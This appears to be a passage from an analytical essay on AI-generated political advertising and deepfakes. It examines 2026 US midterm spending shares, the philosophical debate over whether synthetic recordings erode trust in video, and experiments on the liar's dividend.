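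The researchers followed news reports of AI ads, searched for AI disclaimers in ads, and watched for deepfakes and, later, other AI visuals. AdImpact, a commercial ad tracker, supplied the spending estimates. Disclaimers are of limited help because no federal rule requires them and only about a quarter of the ads on the October list carry one. Michael Franz, a co-director of the project, said in May that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses less obvious uses.

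The totals are thus an undercount of AI use, but they could still overstate deception because they include visual metaphors and harmless filler. The ads the team missed hardly matter for a study of deception if they mostly contain generated handshakes, but they matter a lot if they contain fakes too convincing for journalists to notice.

Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many AI ads go undetected. Suppose one team finds 100 AI ads and a second finds 60, including 40 that the first team also found. This overlap suggests that the first team found about two-thirds of the ads, so the total is around 150. That estimate would probably be low, because the most convincing fakes would escape both teams.

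The rise from 33 ads to 164 also comes partly from better searching. In May the project's coders had just begun work and had not caught up with ads already on the air, so some of the ads they added over the summer were probably old. There was real growth too, because 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the beginning of April.

### Which total to divide by

The dollar figures are small compared with what American campaigns spend on advertising altogether. The final total for the 2026 midterm cycle was $12.06 billion (Political Wire, *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion*, 2026). For earlier dates, the closest AdImpact totals are $6.1 billion, from August (*Political ad spending reaches $6.1 billion as 2026 midterm cycle accelerates*, 2026), and $11.21 billion, from 27 October (Katz, *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $11.21 Billion*, 2026).

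| Count | AI ads | Spending on them | Total ad spending nearest that date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | Just under $2 billion (congressional and governors' races only) | 1.0% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | $6.1 billion | 1.3% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | $11.21 billion | 1.2% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | $12.06 billion | 1.6% |

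The dates don't match exactly, so the September share is slightly too high and the October share slightly too low, but AI ads made up between 1% and 2% of spending throughout. Spending on them a little more than doubled between early September and the election. Total spending also roughly doubled, so most of the growth in AI ad spending was part of the usual autumn increase.

Dividing by the wrong total can badly distort AI's share of ad spending. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* that AI ads took "nearly a quarter" of midterm ad spending. The calculation divides October's $137 million by $565 million, a figure from a March Wesleyan release that covers only House and Senate campaigns. By October, campaigns had spent many times that amount.

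Other totals are defensible but measure different things. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) puts spending through 9 August at almost $3 billion, about half of AdImpact's August figure, presumably because it leaves out smaller races. On that total, the September share would be 2.7%. The party split matters more than the choice of total. In October, Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending on AI ads. If that share held to the end of the cycle, they spent about $165 million on AI ads, or 3% of the $5.51 billion that *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) gives for all Republican advertising. Democrats can't have spent more than about 0.4% of their advertising total on AI ads.

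A national share also hides differences between races. Greenwood reports that $600 million went to the Texas Senate race between James Talarico and Ken Paxton. No published figure shows how much of that paid for AI ads, but if it were $30 million, Texans would have seen them about three times as often as the national share suggests. Spending is also a poor measure of reach online. Tuquero reports that people watched one AI ad about Talarico millions of times.

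### The increase since 2024

Deck's item also says that spending on AI ads was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. The arithmetic is right, since Wesleyan identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle and $187 million is about 3,700 times that. But the 2024 figure is so small that the ratio is very sensitive to errors in it. If counters had missed 90% of the AI advertising in 2024, the true figure would be $500,000 and the ratio would fall to about 370, although the change in what voters saw would be almost the same. In May 2026 Wesleyan called its AI tracking a new line of analysis, so the 2024 search was probably less thorough.

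Comparing shares is more informative. AdImpact puts total spending in the 2024 cycle at $11.2 billion, and $50,000 is 0.0004% of that. AI ads went from almost nothing to 1.6% of spending in two years. That is very fast adoption, but more than 98% of the money still went to ads not known to contain any AI.

### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

Two years earlier, so few cases were known that researchers could examine each one. For their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world in 2024, and judged that 39 were meant to deceive. The rest included parodies, chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, and AI presenters that journalists in Venezuela used to avoid government retribution. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI to campaign, they were apparently trying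 to improve their material, not to mislead anybody.

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. One of the videos turned out to have been made with a hired stage actor instead of AI, so lists like this can include cases that don't belong as well as miss ones that do.

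Part of the cost finding no longer holds in 2026. Tuquero, who covers AI for PolitiFact, said in Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) that AI content in 2024 generally didn't look real enough to be the main source of misinformation. Crude fakes are cheap to reproduce without AI, but a few hundred dollars would not have paid for the double and film crew needed to match the synthetic Talarico.

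The finding holds up better if "similar content" means content that leaves viewers with the same false belief. In the 2020 experiment on invented Elizabeth Warren scandals, a typed headline deceived as many people as a deepfake did, and a headline still costs nothing to write. So Kapoor and Narayanan were probably right that most deception didn't need AI, but no longer right that anyone can cheaply match AI's output without it.

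It is unknown whether half of AI uses are still harmless. Wesleyan's totals mix deceptive ads with open fictions, and they can't be compared with *WIRED*'s collection, which covers notable incidents of every sort worldwide, while Wesleyan's covers paid American ads. Answering the question would require checking, for each ad on the 2026 list, whether its record claim is false and whether an ordinary viewer would accept it.

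### Counting all the fakes, or all the images

A list of AI cases cannot show how much AI adds to the total, because it leaves out fakes made without AI (cheap fakes). Some fact-checkers have counted both. Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh, so AI accounted for less than 5% of the two combined. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in 2024, so AI accounted for about an eighth of the combined total.

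These ratios describe what fact-checkers came across and chose to examine, which may differ from what voters saw. Fact-checkers may have examined a larger share of deepfakes than of miscaptioned photographs, because deepfakes make better stories. But they may also have failed to recognise some convincing deepfakes.

The alternative is to test every image in a large set of political images chosen without regard to AI. *The Meme Is the Message*, by Chang, Chen and colleagues, did this with 239,526 Instagram images from posts about the American presidential election between 5 April and 9 August 2024. An OpenAI detection tool classified about 5.2% of them as AI-generated. The share was 8.4% among the 139 most prominent accounts and 15.3% among memes.

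The method avoids the bias towards famous cases but is sensitive to small errors by the detector, because AI images are rare. Suppose the tool catches 90% of AI images and wrongly flags 2% of the others. A measured share of 5.2% then means a true share of about 3.6%. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is about 0.2%, and nearly all the images it flagged were not made with AI. When two research assistants checked 500 of the images by hand, the study's automated labels for topics and for AI were right roughly 85% to 92% of the time, so errors as large as those in this example are quite possible. The tool may also have missed images made with other companies' models, in which case the true share would be higher.

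Most of what it found was probably not deceptive either. The article's examples include Donald Trump on a film poster and Joe Biden's head on a cyborg. AI images also drew fewer likes and comments than other election images, though the gap was smaller for AI memes. Among misleading posts on X, Drolsbach and colleagues found that the AI ones reached more people than the others. The results are compatible because one study covers all election images and the other only posts that users had flagged as misleading, but they show that the number of images is a poor guide to how many people saw them.

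Nobody has published a count of both AI fakes and fakes made with older techniques that uses the same method for 2024 and 2026. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether AI fakes are adding to the older kind or replacing them.

### What the saving on production buys

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI lowers the cost of making misinformation but not of distributing it. How much that matters depends on how a sender divides its money between the two.

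Suppose a campaign has $1 million for a television ad and would normally spend 5% of it, $50,000, on production. The 5% is an assumption, and the true share varies. If AI removes almost the whole production cost, the airtime budget rises from $950,000 to nearly $1 million, which buys about 5% more airtime. In general,

increase in airtime = production share × fraction of production cost saved ÷ (1 − production share)

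For the television campaign, this gives 0.05 × 1 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3%. The invented local campaign with the hospital video saved 90% of the 40% of its budget that it would have spent on production, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 60%. Cheap production helps a small campaign much more than a large one.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much advertising AI added in 2026. If every dollar on Wesleyan's list came from a budget like the television campaign's, the savings paid for about $10 million of the $187 million, and that $10 million was less than 0.1% of all spending on political advertising. Sponsors would presumably have spent the other $177 million on conventional ads. In that case, AI barely changed the amount of advertising and mainly changed what the ads showed. How much deception it added again depends on how honest the conventional ads would have been.

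Nearly all the time and money spent on an unpaid post goes into making it. If a supporter needs five hours to make a convincing composite by hand and 15 minutes to make an equally convincing picture with AI, they can make 20 times as many pictures in the same time. AI can also make fake news broadcasts cheaper. Ingram's *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem* describes a video in which an invented anchor accused American diplomats of interfering in Bangladesh's elections. Its makers used a tool that costs as little as $24 a month, whereas an older fake of that kind would have needed a presenter and some sort of studio.

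Twenty times as many pictures will not get 20 times as many views, however. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that additional misinformation competes for the same attention, and expect most of it to reach partisans who already agree with it. They add that their reasoning may apply best to polarised, close races in which both parties already reach voters equally well. In a contest for a county office, though, voters may see little about the candidates, so a few dozen fakes could make up much of what they see.

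*Generative Propaganda* disputes the emphasis on cost. If legal and reputational risk is what keeps established consultants from hiding their use of AI, cheaper tools will not lead them to make many more forgeries. Lower costs could matter more for people who publish anonymously, because they have no reputation to protect.

### Faster fakes and new senders

Spending totals and ad counts don't measure how quickly a fake can be made and published. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, notes that ad-makers work to tight deadlines set by the election calendar, and a fake made in an hour is most useful while people are still following a story or just before they vote. The White House published its altered arrest photograph 33 minutes after the original appeared. Senator Tydings was able to answer the 1950 composite the day before the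 vote, but a fake posted on the last evening would leave a candidate no time to respond.

Faster production also helps the target of a fake, since a campaign can make its reply in an hour. Booking television airtime still takes time, whatever tools a sponsor uses. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would need to record, for both older and AI fakes, when the event happened, when the first fake about it appeared and when the first correction appeared.

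The range of people who can make fakes has clearly widened. PolitiFact reported that the New Orleans street magician who made the fake Biden robocall needed neither a studio nor an impersonator. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83% of political consultants used AI tools at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. Those uses include drafting emails and analysing data, so the survey doesn't measure fabricated images.

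Wesleyan's list mostly leaves out amateurs. Spending on the 220 ads in October averaged more than $600,000 per ad, so their sponsors could have afforded an editor or an actor. Studies of social media do include amateurs, but the evidence on whether AI helps them is mixed. Chang and colleagues argue that the cost of video and images has kept ordinary people out of online politics and that AI could let them in. But in their data, the most prominent accounts used AI more than other users did. In 2024, at least, AI seems to have helped people who already had an audience as much as people looking for one.

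### When more of the same starts to act differently

The number of people deceived usually grows roughly in proportion to the number of fakes, or more slowly if the fakes compete for attention. That relationship could change at two or more points.

An increase in fakes does more harm once there are too many for fact-checkers to examine. Suppose fact-checkers in a state can examine 20 images a day. If the number of fakes rises from 10 a day to 20, they can still check all of them, but at 40 a day half go unchecked, and at 200 a day 90% do. In practice checkers would pick the most widely seen fakes first, so the harm would grow more slowly than these figures suggest. Fact-checkers' records would show whether they are near their limit if they logged what they turned away and how long each check took.

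The other is the point at which people stop trusting pictures by default. Suppose a voter cannot tell real clips from fakes by looking, and each month sees ten genuine embarrassing clips of politicians and one fake. By believing them all, the voter is right 91% of the time. If the number of fakes rises to 15, the voter is right only 40% of the time, and it becomes sensible to reject every clip, including the ten genuine ones. A gradual rise in fakes can therefore cause a sudden change in what the voter believes.

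People don't calculate like this, but some researchers expect a similar shift. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, described to Rogelberg voters' temptation to stop believing anything. The relevant share of fakes is the share among striking clips of the politicians a voter follows, which could be high in Texas even though the national share of ad spending is 1.6%.

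Researchers could look for such a shift by showing the same genuine clips to new samples of people every few months, in states with many AI ads and in states with few, and recording how many people reject the clips as fake. If doubt rises steadily with the number of fakes in a state, volume is having an ordinary effect. A sharp jump in doubt above a certain number of fakes would suggest that volume has begun to act differently. The comparison would be imperfect because news reports about deepfakes reach people in every state and may raise doubt even where few fakes circulate.

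## Deciding whether the difference is one of kind

If AI deception differs in kind from older image management, the difference most likely lies in making people doubt genuine recordings. The evidence on how readily people believe AI content, and on how much of it there is, mostly fits a difference in scale. A typed headline about Elizabeth Warren deceived as many people as a deepfake did, and AI ads accounted for less than 2% of political ad spending in 2026. But several philosophers expect convincing synthetic recordings to stop people from treating video and audio as proof, which a century of splicing and retouching did not do.

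### Why a recording counts as evidence

A photograph is evidence because the scene in front of the lens caused it. Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) illustrates this with an 1861 oil painting and an 1865 photograph of Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese. To learn from the painting what Looty looked like, a viewer has to trust the painter's skill and honesty. The photograph depends much less on its maker, because if Looty had a torn ear, the camera would have recorded it whether or not the photographer noticed.

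Kendall Walton, whose 1984 essay shaped the debate, held that someone looking at an old photograph of a dog literally sees the dog across time, much as someone with a telescope sees across space. Many philosophers find it odd to say that we see an animal that died 140 years ago, and Walton was not mainly writing about evidence. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin instead argued that photographs are valuable because of the information they carry. Richard Moran, quoted at length in *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, points out that a camera on a timer takes an equally good picture with nobody present. A photograph keeps its value as a record even if the photographer does not vouch for it, but a statement loses most of its value once we learn that the speaker was not sincerely asserting it.

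AI generation breaks the causal link between an event and its image. Cavedon-Taylor summarises Francesco Pierini's distinction between fakes that alter part of a recording and fakes that a model makes from scratch. In the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, the agent's badge and the lights behind the curtain still record the arrest, but her tears show only what somebody wanted viewers to see. The same is true of everything in a wholly generated video. Such a video is closer to a painting than to a photograph, but viewers are tempted to treat it as a photograph because it looks like one.

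This explains why AI fakes mislead people, but not why they would differ from older fakes. Stalin's retouchers broke the same link when they painted canal water over Nikolai Yezhov.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini bases her argument for a difference on how recordings support the rest of our knowledge. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from other people's statements, and she thinks recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" that keeps those people honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, but he resigned within weeks after a tape from June 1972 showed him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry.

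Rini thinks a less visible effect matters more, which is that people have a reason to describe an event truthfully and carefully when they know somebody may have recorded it. In 2017, after firing the FBI director James Comey, Donald Trump hinted that there might be tapes of their conversations. None appeared, and the hint backfired because it reminded people that Comey had good reason to expect tapes and therefore to tell the truth.

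Rini is less worried that people will believe deepfakes than that they will stop believing recordings. She imagines an audio recording, released late in the 2020 campaign, that sounds like Trump colluding with Russian intelligence. Trump says it is fake. Rini is no admirer of Trump, but says she would seriously doubt the recording herself, because many people would have a motive to fake it. After a few such disputes, she expects people to trust a recording only as much as they trust its source. Politicians could then dismiss any recording that contradicted them, so they would have less reason to be careful about the truth.

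The obvious objection is that Photoshop had existed for decades by 2020 without causing anything like this. Rini offers four replies, and two of them do little to show a difference in kind. She says that video grips people more than still pictures, so losing confidence in it would be more disturbing. That may be true, but it applies equally to video spliced by hand. She also expects machine learning to flood the public with contradictory fakes until people give up judging them, which is an argument about volume.

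Her other two replies are stronger. One concerns fakes made on demand. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured this, but journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed it. The videos settled the matter because nobody thought that anyone could have faked both so quickly. Someone in Lewandowski's position could now claim that the videos were fake.

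The remaining reply is that people have been able to check photographs against video. When a still picture from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for video of the moment to find out what had happened. People could tolerate losing some confidence in photographs because they had better evidence to fall back on. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini warns that they have nothing similar to fall back on if they lose confidence in video.

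### How cheap fakes reduce what a recording tells us

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, raises a similar worry without relying on the backstop. He borrows a measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries information about an event if the signal is more likely when the event has happened than when it has not, and the bigger the gap, the more information it carries. Coral snakes, for example, have bright stripes that warn of venom. If harmless snakes with similar stripes become common, other animals learn less from the stripes, although the coral snakes are as venomous as ever.

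Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on recordings. Suppose 1,000 rumours circulate that a politician has said something outrageous, and 100 of them are true, so anyone who hears one should start out 10% confident in it. A recording surfaces for 90% of the true rumours. Somebody produces a convincing fake for 1% of the false ones at first, and for 10% once fakes become cheap to make.

| Invented figures | Fakes rare | Fakes cheap |
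|---|---|---|
| True rumours with a recording | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False rumours with a recording | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| How many times likelier a recording is if the rumour is true | 90 | 9 |
| Chance that a rumour with a recording is true | 91% | 50% |
| Chance that a rumour without a recording is true | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The same result follows from a rule for updating odds:

odds after seeing the recording = odds before × how many times likelier the recording is if the event happened

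A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90 gives 10 to 1, or 91%, and multiplying by 9 gives even odds, or 50%.

The harm in this example doesn't require any viewer to be fooled. Someone watching one of the 90 genuine recordings could once justifiably have been 91% sure it was genuine, but should now be only 50% sure. Harris similarly argues in *Real Fakes* that fakes can undermine a person's justification for a belief even when the belief is true. Liars also benefit. When fakes are rare, 90 politicians on genuine recordings can falsely say "that's a fake", while only 9 people can say it truthfully. When fakes are common, 90 people can say it truthfully, and nobody can tell the two groups apart by the denial alone.

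The loss falls short of a collapse, though. A recording that raises confidence from 10% to 50% is still strong evidence. The absence of a recording is almost as informative as before, because under these assumptions most true rumours still produce one.

On its own, Fallis's argument supports a difference in scale. The 90 fakes in the right-hand column would do the same damage if people had made them with scissors and impersonators, although AI makes it far more likely that the number will reach 90.

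Combining Fallis's measure with Rini's point about fakes made to order gives a better argument for a difference in kind. Suppose that fakes are easy to make and two unconnected people release recordings of the same event. If each recording is nine times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it did not, together they raise the odds that it happened from 1:9 to 9:1, or from 10% to 90%. The second recording restores nearly all the confidence lost because fakes are easy to make. But if one faker could easily have made both, the second adds almost nothing and confidence stays at about 50%. Older methods made a second matching video very hard to fake, which is why the Lewandowski videos were so convincing. AI could therefore remove the usual way of confirming a doubtful recording, at least where nobody can establish that the two came from different people.

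### Trust in people instead of cameras

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, rejects Rini's starting point, arguing that we have never relied on the camera alone. Drawing on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, he compares recordings to thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and on the standards they worked to, though not on any one person's word. Viewers of news photographs similarly rely on photographers, editors and publishers to follow certain rules. Habgood-Coote also quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who argues that digital photography caused no catastrophe because professionals who manipulate news pictures face punishment.

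If he is right, recordings were never self-sufficient evidence, so deepfakes could not destroy that status. A deceptive deepfake breaks the rules of an existing practice, as misleading edits, false captions and slowed-down clips already did. More violations make recordings gradually less trustworthy.

Habgood-Coote backs this up with history, much of it from Fineman and from Andie Tucher, a historian of journalism. In 1869, a photographer named William Mumler stood trial over pictures he claimed showed the spirits of the dead. The *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" It worried about private reputations and the confusion of future historians, much as people now worry about deepfakes. Two years later, after the defeat of the Paris Commune, Eugène Appert sold pictures of the revolutionaries' supposed atrocities. He photographed the streets, posed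 actors separately, and replaced the actors' heads with those of real Communards. As late as the 1930s, a historian took the pictures for unaltered photographs of staged events. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War. That year, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'".

Tucher found that by the late 1890s journalists had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a professional technique into an insult. Press photographers then won trust by publicly committing to accuracy and denouncing colleagues who manipulated pictures, not by using better cameras.

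This is good evidence that trust in pictures can survive a great deal of fakery, and even that people can build it up afterwards. But the newspapers' reform was slow and incomplete. Newspapers were routinely altering pictures in the 1880s, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing invented scenes in the 1920s. The reform also depended on photographers who had jobs and reputations to lose. Nobody can fire an anonymous account, and the White House responded to criticism of the Levy Armstrong picture by promising more memes. Habgood-Coote's main argument does not depend on how good the fakes are, but part of his case is out of date. He points to the crudeness of deepfakes from 2022, such as one of Volodymyr Zelensky with his head off-centre on his neck, whereas viewers in a 2025 experiment took most clips from a newer generator for real.

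Keith Harris makes a related reply in an earlier article, which Cavedon-Taylor summarises. He argues that deepfakes mainly threaten recordings that arrive without a trustworthy source. The invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose a broadcaster checks its footage so well that its recordings are still 90 times likelier if the event happened than if it didn't, while recordings from anonymous accounts are only three times likelier. A clip on the broadcaster's programme then justifies 91% confidence that the event happened, and the anonymous clip only 25%. Harris concedes that many people trust the wrong sources, but points out that they did so before deepfakes. *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) turns the same idea into a recommendation to look to institutions for a backstop instead of relying on digital tools.

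Rini could accept most of Harris's reply. She predicts that a recording will become only as reliable as the reputation of whoever presents it, and Harris describes the same world but finds it tolerable. They disagree about how much people would lose. The loss would probably fall hardest on witnesses without a reputation, such as bystanders, who can offer footage but not a broadcaster's record of accuracy. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront people who would not otherwise have believed them.

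Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, make a more optimistic argument from biology. They accept that deepfakes increase false alarms, but think the threat to knowledge may still be negligible. Animal signals remain useful despite mimics, partly because mimicry stops working when it becomes too common. If harmless snakes with bright stripes were everywhere, predators would ignore the stripes and the mimics would gain nothing. Similarly, if deepfakes were everywhere, people would ignore them.

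The argument holds for fakers who want to be believed. It is much less reassuring about doubt, because genuine recordings lose credibility along with the fakes, just as the coral snake loses its protection when predators stop avoiding striped snakes. A politician with something to hide would benefit if people ignored all recordings. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also list the cost of faking among the things that keep photographs reliable, and AI has reduced that cost.

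### One source of misinformation among several

In *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, Sorell (2022) doubts that technical quality gives deepfakes much of an advantage. A secret recording of the film producer Harvey Weinstein pressing an actress to come to his hotel room has no picture, and its poor sound made it more convincing because people expect hidden microphones to sound bad. Photographs of a young Justin Trudeau in brownface embarrassed him when he was Canada's prime minister, and Sorell suggests that an ordinary doctored photograph could do the same to another politician. A campaign also needs to know which voters are undecided, what worries them, when to strike and where they will be looking. According to Sorell, AI makes a fake easier to produce but doesn't supply any of this knowledge, though he was writing before campaigns had today's tools.

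Sorell objects to Fallis that deepfakes are not all alike. A film in which a synthetic Franklin Roosevelt acts out things the real one did can spread widely without misleading anybody. Fakes also do no damage just by existing. A Londoner who has never heard of a minor Moldovan television actor is no worse informed if there are many deepfakes of that actor. The 10% in the invented example should therefore count only convincing fakes that reach a particular viewer and show people that viewer cares about. This reduces the effect without removing it, since many voters care about prominent politicians.

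Sorell also thinks Rini exaggerates how often recordings keep people honest. Hardly anybody speaks more truthfully to a casual acquaintance because a camera might be near. Recordings matter in disputes, such as criminal trials and journalists' investigations. The Nixon tape had its effect when most Americans followed a few news organisations that broadly agreed on the facts. A similar tape today would reach an audience whose attention is divided, so it could hardly shake everyone's confidence at once.

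Sorell's most striking example is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Television showed it live to a huge audience, yet millions still denied or explained away what they had seen. He asks what further harm deepfakes could do if people can already reinterpret live pictures.

The example weakens Rini's argument less than it seems to. As Sorell acknowledges, prosecutors used recordings of that day in criminal cases. The footage did not persuade committed partisans, but it carried weight in court, where people had to examine it and reach a decision. Fakes that look reliable would put that kind of use at risk. Courts, editors and undecided voters could all be worse off, even if recordings already fail to persuade partisans.

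### Experiments on denial and doubt

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording or report as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term and predicted that the benefit would grow as the public learned about deepfakes.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) describe the most direct test in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*. In five studies between 2020 and 2022, they showed more than 15,000 American adults video or text news stories about real scandals in which politicians of both parties had made offensive remarks, for instance about race or gender. Some participants then read a response in which the politician called the story misleading or a deepfake and added that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. Others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response.

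In one study, politicians kept more support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation when people had read about it in text. Of those who read only about the scandal, 44% said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the false claim. The claim worked better than silence or an apology, and it worked even on supporters of the other party. When people saw the scandal on video, the researchers found no significant benefit in most cases.

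A difference in kind would require almost the opposite pattern. The dividend appeared where the evidence was a written report, and politicians were calling newspapers liars long before AI. It mostly did not appear for video, which deepfakes are supposed to undermine. The video result suggests that Rini's backstop was still working in 2022, but it doesn't show that the backstop is working now, because the public has since seen much better fakes and many more of them. Schiff and colleagues say their latest study suggests that false claims of deepfakes might become more effective as awareness grows. They found no decline in trust in the media and some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend.

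Other research has looked at doubt that arises from watching a deepfake. Sorell cites an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick with a representative sample of 2,005 people in Britain. They used a 2018 video in which a synthetic Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, insults Trump. One group saw only the four-second insult, another saw a 26-second extract, and a third saw the full video, which reveals the trick. They then asked participants whether Obama had ever called Trump by that insult.

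| Version | Said yes (deceived) | Said "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Four-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The clips without the reveal left 8 or 9 percentage points more people unsure, but did not deceive more people. Uncertain participants also reported less trust in news on social media. That link is weaker evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty. They attributed only a tiny loss of trust to the extra uncertainty, about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and seeing a deceptive clip had no separate effect on trust. Part of the uncertainty may come from the question, as nobody can know what Obama has said in private.

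The experiment supports Rini's view that doubt is a more common reaction to a deepfake than false belief. But it had no group that saw an older kind of fake, such as an impersonator filmed from a distance, so it cannot show that AI was needed to create the doubt.

In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) examine whether suspicion of AI goes together with doubts about elections. They surveyed 1,003 American adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, people who thought they had often seen synthetic campaign material were less confident in the election results.

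These figures are correlations, so they do not show that AI material damages confidence in elections. Someone who already believes that elections are crooked is likely to suspect trickery in campaign videos too, so the distrust may come first. A third factor, such as the news a person follows, could also produce both. The study measured how much synthetic material people believed they had seen, which could be very different from how much they had actually seen. Labarre and Christoffersen also found that people who distrust professional news media were more tolerant of candidates using such material, while confidence in elections was not independently related to tolerance. To find out whether distrust in elections or perceived exposure comes first, researchers would have to question the same people several times as AI ads spread.

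### Genuine footage that people called fake

The most serious known case comes from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and disappeared from public view for months. When he reappeared in a video late that year, some opponents said the video was machine-generated, and some thought that he was dead and that the army was using a synthetic image to hide his death. Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Bongo later appeared in public, and the video now seems unlikely to have been a deepfake.

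The Bongo case shows that knowing deepfakes exist can be enough to discredit a recording, even when nobody has made a deepfake. The technology's contribution is harder to judge. A president's long, unexplained absence would have produced rumours of a death or a double anyway, and earlier plotters could have claimed the footage was old. The accusation also came from Bongo's enemies rather than from a politician escaping blame, so it was not a liar's dividend in the usual sense.

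American examples so far have ended less dramatically. The pictures of Kamala Harris's rally crowd and of Mitch McConnell in hospital both proved genuine, so the backstop worked, though verifying the McConnell picture showed how much effort it can take to maintain.

Public officials also disowned genuine recordings without mentioning AI. In 2018, a Japanese reporter released audio of Junichi Fukuda, a senior finance ministry official, sexually harassing her. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned. In some later disputes over audio, according to Schiff and colleagues, experts could not say for certain whether a recording was genuine. That kind of doubt would give someone in Fukuda's position a better chance than his excuse did. Counting these denials before and after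 2022, and recording how many succeeded, would be more informative than collecting the most alarming ones.

### A test for a difference in kind

A change in kind means something slightly different in this comparison than it does for the philosophers. Rini counts video as changed in kind if viewers who once relied on the camera now have to rely on the maker's word. For a judge assessing a political image, that shift matters only if it has an effect that older fakes could not have had. The judge can ask four questions about each effect that a critic alleges.

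1. What exactly is the effect? "Damage to democracy" is too vague to test, while "viewers believe that she cried" and "voters reject a genuine clip" are specific enough.
2. What is the nearest older method, if the sender has all the money, time and skill available?
3. Would enough of that method have produced the same effect? If so, the difference is one of scale, however large it is.
4. If not, is there evidence that the effect has happened and that AI caused it? If there is none, the claim of a difference in kind remains unproven.

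If the alleged effect is doubt about recordings, the judge should consider all older fakes together when answering the second question, because a single image rarely makes people lose trust in them.

One effect of the altered photograph of Levy Armstrong is the false belief that she sobbed during her arrest. Retouching, the nearest older method, could have produced the same belief, so the difference is one of scale, mainly in how quickly the image can be made and how much skill it takes. The photograph may also lead people to stop trusting the White House's photographs of arrests. A government that retouched its opponents' faces by hand often enough would give people the same reason to distrust it. This difference is also one of scale, because the doubt is about the sender and not about photography.

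Ken Paxton's "King James" ad is a harder case because it shows a moving, speaking James Talarico. The deception still differs from older methods in scale, because a campaign could have made viewers falsely believe he gave this speech by using a voice impersonator alone, or a film studio and a good double.

The ad might differ in kind because it gives voters a reason to doubt real recordings. Suppose a genuine and damaging video of Talarico surfaces, and he says it is another AI fake. Voters who have watched a synthetic Talarico speak in his own voice would have some reason to believe him. Enough impersonator tapes could have given him the same excuse for an audio recording, but a much weaker one for a clear close-up video, since no number of doubles would let an opponent show any candidate saying new words, within a day, from several angles. The answer to the third question is therefore probably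 no, at least for video.

The answer then depends on the fourth question, for which evidence is missing. Schiff and colleagues mostly found that denials did not work against video, but their participants had not yet seen ads like Paxton's. It is therefore plausible but unproven that such ads create a new kind of doubt. Researchers could help settle this by repeating the video experiment after showing some participants a synthetic candidate and others an impersonator. If denials of genuine video worked only for participants who had seen the synthetic candidate, and failed for the others however many impersonators they had watched, that would be evidence of a difference in kind.

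## Deciding whether rules should target AI or deception

Legislators have had to write rules without knowing whether AI deception differs from older deception in kind or only in scale. They can choose an AI-use rule, which applies whenever a sponsor made an ad with AI, or a deception rule. A deception rule applies whenever an image is falsely presented as a record of an event and an ordinary viewer would believe it, however the image was made.

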